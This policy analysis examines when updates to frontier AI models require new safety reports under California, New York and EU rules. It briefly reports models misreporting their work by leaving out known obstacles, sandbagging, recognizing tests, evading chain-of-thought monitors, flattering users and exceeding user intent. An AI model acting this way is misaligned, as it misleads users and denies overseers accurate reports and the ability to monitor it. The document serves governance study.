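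The state laws would apply to GPT-4o only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, and OpenAI has never disclosed that figure. If they did apply, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the update was substantial. Under a test based on catastrophic risk, OpenAI would probably have decided it wasn't, because flattery is unlikely to cause 50 deaths in a single incident. But if the test were like the one in AB 2013, California's law on training data, almost any material change in performance would have counted as substantial.

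The EU Code applies to more of this case because it covers a model's propensities and treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. A model that tells hundreds of millions of people what they want to hear could well undermine a company's reasons for accepting that risk. But OpenAI didn't know about the problem before the release, so it would have had no grounds to update the Model Report by then. By the time it could have finished a new assessment, it had restored the old version and the old report was accurate again.

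Even the best-worded trigger would have failed in April 2025, because the developer's tests didn't measure what had changed.

### GPT-4.1, April 2025: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card eleven days before the GPT-4o update. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways to interact with it and was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a card. This case also came before the duties in any of the three places took effect.

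OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model was reasonable in the everyday sense of "frontier", because o3 was stronger. But GPT-4.1 was a big improvement on GPT-4o. It solved 54.6 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, compared with 33.2 percent for GPT-4o.

Under the state laws, whether GPT-4.1 needed a new report depends on its training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. If the compute was above the threshold, a spokesperson's description of the model wouldn't matter, and a 21-point gain would make it very hard to argue that the model was neither new nor substantially modified. If it was below, the laws wouldn't require a report, however good the model was at programming.

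The EU threshold is ten times lower, so the Code would be more likely to apply. If GPT-4.1 came from a large pre-training run of its own, OpenAI would need a Model Report by release. If OpenAI built it on an earlier model's pre-training run, the Commission would treat the two as one model. OpenAI would then have to update the existing report only if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer held.

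Heidecke's comparison with o3 resembles the Code's standard for "similarly safe or safer" models, but general intelligence is only part of that standard. A new model that met the standard would still need a report.

### GPT-5.6: a preview, a launch and another checkpoint

California's law was in force by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners access. *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had agreed to a limited start at the US government's request. This was a deployment unless the partners were mainly evaluating the models. The law requires a report on new frontier models by the day they are deployed, and OpenAI met that deadline.

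The general release followed 13 days later with a second full card, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's overall view of the hacking risk hadn't changed. When it announced the preview, OpenAI had reported that Sol could find bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some building blocks of an attack, but hadn't produced a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. In July it again placed Sol below Critical, because the model had been unable to carry out whole attacks on well-defended targets by itself.

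The July card opens with a summary of the main safety findings, which compares GPT-5.6 with earlier models such as GPT-5.5. In programming tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. The summary doesn't explain how the July release differed from the June preview, which matters for deciding whether the model was "substantially modified."

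If the weights were the same, California didn't require the second card. In the EU, the much wider access could still be a reason to update the Model Report. If none of the partners was in the EU, the first Model Report was due on 9 July instead.

The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI linked to Sol later that month, may have given the company grounds to update the Model Report, but it had no effect on Sol's transparency report in California. The public doesn't know whether OpenAI made that update.

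On 6 August OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT under the same names. Codex, its programming tool, and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions, so customers could use two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a 28-page card published with the update, distinguishes them by month.

Like the July versions, the August versions were rated "High" for hacking and biology and below High for AI self-improvement. On a 550-task DNA design test, Sol's score fell from 13.7 to 12.55 percent, well within the standard error of about 2 points. Its refusals of dangerous biology requests improved slightly. OpenAI considered the new versions similar to the old ones at hacking.

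OpenAI also took some shortcuts. It skipped the self-improvement tests because Sol had performed much like the July version on several intelligence tests. It skipped one biology test because the result couldn't have changed the overall rating. It ran the hacking tests on near-final checkpoints, and reported that it had added no new training meant to improve hacking between those checkpoints and the released versions. These shortcuts are reasonable for a small update, but testing near-final checkpoints means that even a report published on release day can describe a slightly different model from the one customers get.

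It is unclear whether California required the August card. OpenAI's framework has no explicit test for a substantial modification, and a test based on the three risk ratings would have indicated that no report was needed. But the card looks as if it could serve as a report. A footnote covers several of California's seven basic items by giving OpenAI's website, a way to contact the company, its usage policies and a link to the list of supported languages. The weakest part may be the summary of outside evaluators' involvement, because the card mentions third-party testers only in passing and has no section on their work.

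In the EU, the test results alone gave OpenAI little reason to update the Model Report. The wider release gave it more reason, because the update replaced GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's everyday model, including for free users, and so brought a model rated High in two areas to many more people. OpenAI still described the models as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably attacking well-defended targets on their own, but it didn't discuss the Hugging Face break-in, which had become public two weeks earlier. Most of the attacking agents were copies of a stronger, unreleased model, so the statement about Sol may well be right, but a reader would want to know how OpenAI had taken the incident into account.

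### Two more checkpoints in the August card

The August card also contains results for two earlier updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, from May and June. For the June update, OpenAI links to a ChatGPT release note dated 24 June. The table shows how often the model's answers stayed within OpenAI's safety policies on deliberately difficult tests.

| Test | Original version | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
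| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% |

The updates clearly changed how the model behaved, mostly for the better. They closely resemble the GPT-4o update, except that OpenAI had now measured the behavior in question. None of these measurements concerned catastrophic risk, so a developer using a risk-based test could decide that California required no report. It could also conclude that its reasons for accepting the systemic risks under the EU Code were unaffected.

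There were probably other changes as well. OpenAI says in its July card that it is "continually iterating" on its models, and that its figures for older ones come from recent snapshots, so they may differ from those in earlier cards. This allows a fair comparison with the product customers had just before the new release, but it is less useful for measuring how far a model has drifted from the version in its own card. If an old model's score rose from 50 to 58 percent after launch and its successor scores 62, the new card shows a 4-point gain, although the total since the old model's card is 12 points.

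### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical for hacking. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the model's refusals were much harder to get around than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

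GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 75 days later, with its own full document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The number suggests a modest revision. The card's findings, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes and discusses, show that a good deal had changed:

- It was the first model OpenAI had released that reached High for AI self-improvement.
- OpenAI considered it and its smaller sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, the most capable models it had released for hacking, though GPT-6 Astra was already at the top level.
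- Resistance to jailbreaks got worse during development, so OpenAI adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests.
- It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.
- It showed more signs of recognizing when it was in a test.
- In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

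It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz doesn't find this reassuring, because if a model recognizes tests more often, its good behavior in them is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Its alignment can therefore be worse even if its score is the same. A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities might also do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz raises this as a possible reason that scores on the biology tests for the High level fell slightly.

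Under almost any reading of its rules, California would require a report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra "our new frontier model", so the company would struggle to argue in court that the model was an insubstantial revision of an old one. The advertising doesn't settle the legal question, but the higher self-improvement rating and the changes in behavior also support requiring a report.

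The EU rules would also require a report. If OpenAI had accepted the risk of losing control of GPT-6 Astra partly because it could monitor the model's reasoning, a version better at evading the monitors would weaken the case for accepting that risk, even if its test scores in biology and hacking were the same. In the September card, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could evade its internal monitors in some sabotage tasks when told to try. Whether the Commission would call GPT-6.2 a new model or a version of GPT-6 depends on whether they share a pre-training run, but OpenAI would have to send the AI Office a new or updated report either way.

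A six-month timetable would have missed this update. So would a test based only on whether the hacking rating had risen, because GPT-6 Astra was already in the highest category.

### Full cards, addenda and appendices

OpenAI released several other versions between the two Astras and documented them in different ways. It first covered GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to the Astra card and then, after an update, in a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). GPT-6.1 Terra was a point release, like GPT-6.2, but OpenAI covered it in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For its life sciences model, OpenAI also published an addendum, *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which has eight biology tests and a section on restricting access to trusted users.

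| Date in 2026 | Release | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6, limited preview | Full card |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6, general release | Full card |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, updated in ChatGPT | Separate card for the update |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Full card |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Appendix to the Astra card |
| 29 September | Dots, agents that run on GPT-6 Astra | Appendix to the Astra card |
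| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, updated | Separate card for the update |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the Astra card |
| 30 October | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Addendum |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Full card |

That is ten documents in less than five months, which weakens the argument that companies can't write something about every notable update. The practice also predates California's duty. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* covered GPT-5.2 and explained that the company's approach to reducing the risks was largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

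In California, it makes no legal difference whether a document is a card, an addendum or an appendix. A company can split the required items between a main card and an addendum if the two together are complete and correct. An addendum can be easier to use than another full card because it focuses on what is new. But if it refers to the older card for, say, the safeguards, OpenAI has to make sure that the description is still accurate.

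Companies also edit the cards, a separate problem that a change log helps with. In the log of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI records that on 9 September it expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable, and removed a chart it thought might confuse readers. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test incorrectly. The log doesn't indicate that the model itself changed on either date.

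Only the EU Code could require a new report because of such a correction. Under the state laws, a company that left a serious error in place might be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but an error in a health score is very unlikely to count as one.

### New products and prompts on the same weights

The appendix of 29 September covers Dots, a product rather than a model. Dots are always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes them as built on existing model and agent capabilities, which suggests that it didn't train the model further for them. An agent that runs all day has many more chances than a chatbot to do something harmful without anyone watching.

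In California, OpenAI could have argued that it had no new obligations because the model itself hadn't changed. That argument would fail under the EU Code, which would have required OpenAI to consider whether its reasons for accepting GPT-6 Astra's risks had assumed that people would supervise the model more closely. OpenAI did publish something, so the public at least knows that it considered the product's safety separately.

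A case that predates all three sets of duties shows how much a prompt can change a model's behavior. On 7 July 2025 xAI changed the instructions for the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. The new instructions encouraged it to be blunt, not to worry about offending people, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Over about 16 hours Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI then removed the instructions, apologized and said the fault was in code separate from the underlying language model. It had been publishing Grok's system prompts since May, so outsiders could see some of the wording, but it issued no card or addendum for the change.

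Under the state laws, xAI would probably have decided that no report was due, because the weights were the same and offensive posts are far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. It could reach the same result under the EU Code, whose safety chapter it has since signed. But the Model Report, which includes the prompt, would be out of date, and xAI would first have to ask whether the episode undermined its reasons for accepting a systemic risk such as harmful manipulation. The answer might be different if the same kind of edit had told an agent to ignore warnings while it ran a company's computers.

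During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used a prompt for the opposite purpose, changing the system prompt to reduce the flattery before it restored the old weights. A rule requiring a full report before each prompt change would have delayed that repair, unless the rule made an exception for urgent fixes.

### Anthropic and Google in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 as a replacement for Claude Opus 4, which was less than three months old. It published an addendum to the existing system card the same day. The new version scored 74.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.5 percent for the old one. Anthropic said the update met neither of its triggers for a full assessment, which are based on effective compute and elapsed time. It ran many of the tests anyway and published the results.

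The state laws were not yet in force, so this update only illustrates how they would apply. Under a test like its old one, Anthropic could have decided the update was insubstantial and published nothing. The EU duties for new models had begun three days before the release. But Anthropic had launched Opus 4 in May, and under the Commission's broad definition the two could count as a single older model, with a grace period until 2027. If the Code had applied in full, a 2-point gain in programming would hardly have undermined Anthropic's reasons for accepting the risks, though changes in other abilities could have.

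Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from before the duties took effect, is a less clear-cut example. Google released an "experimental" version on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card, its name for a system card, on 16 April. In California, a report published 22 days after deployment would now be late. Calling the version "experimental" would not change that unless Google had given people access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

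On 6 May Google released a version that was better at programming and made fewer errors when using tools. It also redirected the old version's name, which contained the date 25 March, to the new model. Developers who had chosen a dated version, presumably to avoid surprises, got different weights without changing anything. Google announced this in a blog post and later revised the existing model card.

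Under the state laws, Google would have had to decide whether the May version was substantially modified. Its improved programming ability might have qualified if it also made the model better at hacking. Under the EU Code, Google would have compared the new results with the reasons in its Model Report. If those reasons still held, it could have switched to the May version without updating the report. If California had required a report, the later revision of the model card would have missed the deadline.

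### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The most prominent dispute over OpenAI's SB 53 reports is about their contents. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation covers the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the general release of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra.

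OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which California requires it to follow, has four categories of risk: hacking, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also has risk tiers numbered one to three. The Midas Project complains that OpenAI didn't assign a tier in any category for any of the three releases. It considers the missing loss-of-control tiers especially serious, because the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did use in its cards, has no such category.

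OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

The missing tiers matter less than they might seem to for hacking and biology. OpenAI defines Tier 3 for hacking in almost the same words as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 2 closely matches High, so a reader can infer that GPT-6 Astra belongs in Tier 3. OpenAI also promises in the framework to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory.

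The complaint is stronger for loss of control. OpenAI states in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk and documents the results in what California calls the transparency report. It describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, but that doesn't mean it ignores them. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including detection by monitors that read its chain of thought. The GPT-6 Astra card contains evidence on whether the model can do this but, according to the Midas Project, no conclusion.

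The omission also makes later updates harder to judge. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitors in some tests. Because OpenAI didn't assign the earlier model a tier, readers have no baseline for judging whether the update raised the tier, for example from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

All three releases had cards, so the Midas Project wasn't accusing OpenAI of shipping an update without a report, or of wrongly treating one as insubstantial. In February it had made a different complaint, arguing that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for a high hacking risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed this one couldn't.

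As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have acted against a developer for failing to treat an update as substantial, and no one is known to have publicly alleged such a failure under any of the three sets of rules. The California attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI concerns incidents, not updates. The closest case is GPT-5.4 Pro, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover. Critics pointed out online that Pro had no card, but their complaint is about a variant sold alongside the documented model, not an update to it, and no authority is known to have taken it up.

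The lack of cases doesn't show that companies have reported every substantial update. Skipped reports are hard to detect, and OpenAI is the easiest company to check because its documentation is the most detailed.

### Types of update under the three sets of rules

The table assumes a large developer offers the model in all three places and has signed the EU Code, and that the model is above every compute threshold unless otherwise noted in the row. "Report" in the EU column means a new or updated Model Report. "The developer decides" means the developer makes the first judgment and a regulator could challenge it later.

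| Type of update | Example | California | New York, from 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release of a new model, including a preview for customers | GPT-5.6 preview | Report | Report | Report |
| Further training that raises a catastrophic-risk rating | GPT-6.2 Astra | Report | Report | Report |
| Further training that leaves the ratings unchanged | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides |
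| Further training that changes everyday behavior | GPT-4o, April 2025 | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides |
| Return to a version that already has a report | GPT-4o after the withdrawal | No report | No report | No report |
| New tools or a new product, same weights | Dots | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides |
| New system prompt, same weights | Grok, July 2025 | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides |
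| Removal of a safeguard that the case for accepting the risk relied on | A looser biology filter | The developer decides | The developer decides | Report |
| Many more users, same model | GPT-5.6, if the weights were the same in June and July | No report | No report | The developer decides |
| Serious incident, same model | GPT-5.6 Sol after the Hugging Face attack | No report | No report | The developer decides |
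| Corrected or better tests, same model | GPT-6 Astra's health scores | No report | No report | The developer decides |
| Six months of small changes to one of the company's most capable models, with no exception available | A flagship with monthly checkpoints | The developer decides | The developer decides | Report |
| New model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations | Possibly GPT-4.1 | No report | No report | Report |

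## Proposals for a clearer trigger

In most of the hard cases so far, the developer decides whether its own update needs a report. Lawmakers could replace that judgment with a rule based on added training compute, measured changes in the model's abilities, or fixed dates. They could also require a public log of every version a developer serves, or periodic reports on the whole company. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have dealt with product changes for decades, and some of their methods would work for AI.

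### Added compute

Under a compute trigger, a developer would have to produce a new report once it had used a set number of additional operations to train an existing model. The developer would know the threshold before it started, so nobody would have to argue about what "substantial" means, and an auditor could check the developer's count against its computing records.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, a fine-tuned model would have counted as a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Most smaller changes would have produced a "derivative" of the original model. A developer would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release, but not for a derivative if it had already filed one for the original.

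On Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, 3×10^25 operations take about 17 million chip-hours, or 69 days on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $33 million, so the operations threshold was much harder to reach than the cost threshold. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run, which made its model far better at mathematics, took about 101,000 chip-hours. At the same speed and price, that is roughly 2×10^23 operations and $200,000, so a developer could have repeated the run 150 times without reaching the operations threshold.

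Adding a browser or removing a filter uses no training compute. The drafters knew that such changes matter, because they listed both as "post-training modifications" and required developers to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't cause critical harm. But the attorney general might have learned of such a change only from the next annual statement.

The bill also had gaps in its wording. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a $5 million fine-tuning run produced neither a covered model nor a derivative, while connecting the same model to a browser did produce a derivative. This was almost certainly a mistake. The bill did not specify whether to add up successive rounds of fine-tuning. Two rounds of 2×10^25 operations together exceed the threshold, but a developer could have argued that the second round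 modified a derivative rather than "a covered model".

Lawmakers could fix the splitting problem by counting all training since the last report, and they could also lower the threshold, for example to 1 percent of the model's original compute. A model trained with 2×10^26 operations would then need a new report after another 2×10^24, which 10,000 H100s can perform in less than five days. A company that trained continuously at that rate would have to file more than 70 reports a year, but a run the size of DeepSeek's would use only a tenth of the compute needed to trigger one.

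Developers could also dispute which compute to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide large parts of their work if they are allowed to leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise the further problem that if a model keeps learning while customers use it, all the compute used to run it might count as training. A compute trigger is therefore useful as a backstop for very large training runs, but staying below it shouldn't excuse a company from reporting.

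### Measured change in capability

A capability trigger would require a report when a model's score on tests of dangerous abilities rose by a set amount. It measures the report's subject more directly, and it can cover gains from new tools and longer thinking time as well as from training. A May 2024 version of SB 1047 used expected performance as one way to decide which models to cover. Lawmakers later dropped that criterion and added a minimum training cost, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts.

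Either the developer or an outside body could test an updated model. The developer has the unfiltered model and the best tools, but it wants to release the update. A government institute or an independent evaluator such as METR has less reason to want a low score, but it needs staff and early access to the model. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a capability-based definition of frontier models in consultation with the private sector. The same agency could choose the tests for updates.

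A developer that picked its own tests could make an update's effect look small in many ways. It could use a benchmark on which the old version already scored 97 percent, limit the model's thinking time, or run so few tasks that even a large gain might be due to luck. It could also test only abilities that the new training hadn't targeted.

Anthropic's own figures show how much the choice of test matters. In August 2026 the company disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than its flagship, Claude Mythos 5. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent on 449 real research and engineering problems from inside the company. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so the gain is almost certainly real. On Anthropic's version of a broad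 capability index, Model 2 was ahead by only about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error. The two measures also rank earlier models differently, with Mythos 5 ahead of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on the index but 4.5 points behind it on the internal problems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one triggers legal duties, and the public currently depends on developers to look for them.

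An outside body could reduce both problems by fixing the tests in advance, keeping some of the tasks secret and always comparing the new version with the last one that had a report. If a test produced no useful result, because the old version had already scored near the maximum or the model refused to take part, the change could be presumed material, which would give the developer a reason to want good tests. But the testing would be expensive if companies updated their models every month, and capability scores would still not reveal a looser filter or a greater tendency to deceive.

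### A fixed calendar

If reports are due on fixed dates, nobody has to decide whether an update is big enough to require one. Anyone can see when a public report is late, and a company gains nothing by splitting a large change into small ones. The EU Code's six-month rule works partly this way, and SB 1047 would have required an annual audit and an annual statement for as long as a model remained in use.

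The weakness of a fixed schedule is delay, which can be longer than the interval between reports because each report also needs a cutoff date. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report Anthropic published on 14 August covered events only up to 15 July. On a six-month schedule with the same 30-day lag, a change made on 16 July would first appear in a report the following February, about seven months later. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after 75 days, so a model could be released and replaced between reports.

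A shorter interval reduces the delay but produces more paperwork about models that haven't changed. For those models, a developer could file a one-page statement that its last report is still accurate, and face a possible penalty if the statement is false. Even a monthly report would come too late to warn anyone before a dangerous release, so scheduled reporting works best alongside a rule that requires some reports before deployment.

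### A public log of every served version

A log would be a public list, with a short entry for each version a company makes available to customers. An entry might contain:

- the names under which the company serves the version, and the dates
- a fingerprint of the weights, meaning a short code that software computes from them and that changes if any weight changes
- whether the company changed the weights, tools, thinking time, system prompt or safeguards
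- the safety report that covers the version, and the reason if the company didn't write a new one

With a public log of updates, a company could not treat an update as minor without leaving a record. The log would also help close the gap Abraham and Bucknall found between the models companies serve and the models their safety documents describe. For example, a researcher who measured a jump in a model's hacking ability could see from the log that the company had changed the weights three times since its last report.

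American chemicals law uses a list in a similar way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of substances that companies have made in the country, and any substance not on it is "new" by definition, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. An AI law could likewise define a version as new if it wasn't in the log. That would settle what "new" means, but lawmakers would still have to decide which new versions need a full report.

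Critics could fairly object that a log records changes without showing whether they matter. Companies often run many experimental versions at once, so hundreds of trivial entries could make it hard to spot the one that records the removal of a safeguard. Attackers might also read the log to find the version with the weakest filter. To limit these problems, a company could group entries by type of change, publish them weekly and give sensitive details only to a regulator.

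Only someone with access to the weights, such as an auditor, could check the fingerprints. Researchers without that access could send a model the same questions every day and test whether its answers had shifted more than chance would explain. This would reveal some unlogged changes, but not whether the weights or the system prompt had changed.

### Reports on the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question of what counts as a new model by having the law regulate large developers instead of individual models. As an example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At regular intervals, each company would disclose whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them.

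They compare AI companies to banks. A drug's maker normally can't do anything to make it riskier after it leaves the factory, but a bank's failure can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. An AI company likewise keeps control of its models after release, and some of its risks don't come from any single model. For example, a highly capable agent that knows nothing about bioweapons might work with a weaker model that knows about them. A thief might also steal a training method that no model report describes.

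The plan still requires judgment. Between the regular reports, a company would have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a "substantial capability gain" or a substantial added risk of severe harm, and people could disagree about what is substantial. But a mistake would do less damage, because the next regular report would have to cover the change anyway.

A company might try to avoid such a law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. They have a weaker answer to the worry that small companies will eventually build dangerous models too. They concede that their approach might not be adequate then, but argue that the leading companies would still need special rules.

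Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a working example of a clearer trigger. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models, but they cover internal models only when Anthropic decides that these could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The commitment is voluntary, and Anthropic can change its terms. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report, which lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to the coverage dates.

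That report contained information that no release-based trigger would have produced. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and data generation, although it had no plans to release the model. It also disclosed that an internal setting had switched off the filters against dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with its models in that time. The setting also turned off logging, which helps explain why nobody noticed for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

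Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractor chats when it published its previous Risk Report in February. In August it downgraded that report's verdict, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Regular reports give a company a chance to correct itself, but the February report shows that they can also be wrong when a company mistakenly believes its safeguards are working.

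### What METR's reviews found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and its reviews are the best available evidence of the reports' value. In March 2026, it published reviews of two versions of a report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging Anthropic's work (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second version.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. It found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research was very low. A reader who had seen only Anthropic's report might have thought the case was stronger than it was, though METR's finding doesn't mean the risk was high. METR again expected the company to revise the public text.

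A similar problem arose with the August report, in which Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research but had not reached one of its early warning thresholds, twice the pace it would have had without AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed.

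METR published a more current study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which uses extensive non-public data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The public can therefore read METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

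The reviewers' access and independence have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

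Outside reviewers can also cover several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. All four took part voluntarily, and a law would be needed to keep a company from dropping out when bad findings were likely.

Company-wide reports are therefore valuable mainly when someone independent checks them. They are also a poor guide to individual updates, because a customer can't tell from an assessment of the whole company whether last week's checkpoint is better at hacking.

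### Changed medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk medical device usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Federal regulations require the maker to apply again if it makes a major change to the device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. "Significantly" is about as vague as "substantially", and here too the maker is the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

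The FDA does more than the state AI laws to make this workable. It publishes flowcharts and worked examples. It tells makers to compare a changed device with the last version it cleared, so the comparison includes every small change made since then. A maker that decides not to apply for a new clearance keeps a written justification, which FDA inspectors can ask to see. All of these practices would work for AI, and New York's DIGIT probably has the authority to make similar rules.

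Reviewing each change to a frontier model in advance would be too slow. The FDA aims to decide on these applications within 90 days of review time, while OpenAI published documents for ten releases in less than five months. Makers of medical software had a milder version of the same problem, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA approve plans for future changes. A typical plan describes the changes the maker expects, the tests and passing scores for each, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves a plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without a new application.

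Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on scans from more hospitals, as long as it still finds at least 90 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test cases. If an updated version finds only 87 percent, the maker can't release it under the plan. If the maker wants the program to look for tumors too, it has to apply again.

An AI developer could publish a similar plan in its launch report. The developer might say that it expects to train the model on programming every month with reinforcement learning, and promise a new report before releasing any version that scores above 45 percent on a hacking test or has weaker biology filters. Updates within those limits would need only a log entry. The EU Code already requires part of this, since a Model Report must outline the next six months of development and the conditions under which the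 developer's case for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

The comparison is limited because a stroke program does one job, and its maker can test most of what matters about it. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might learn to do, and fine-tuning on insecure code has changed models' behavior on unrelated subjects. A plan for an AI model would therefore need broad tests and an expiry date. The state laws also give no agency the power to approve such a plan, so a company could still set loose limits for itself.

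### Changed aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs and sorts later changes by their effects. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the maker needs a new certificate. For changes in between, the maker can amend the existing certificate, but a "significant" change generally has to meet the latest safety standards.

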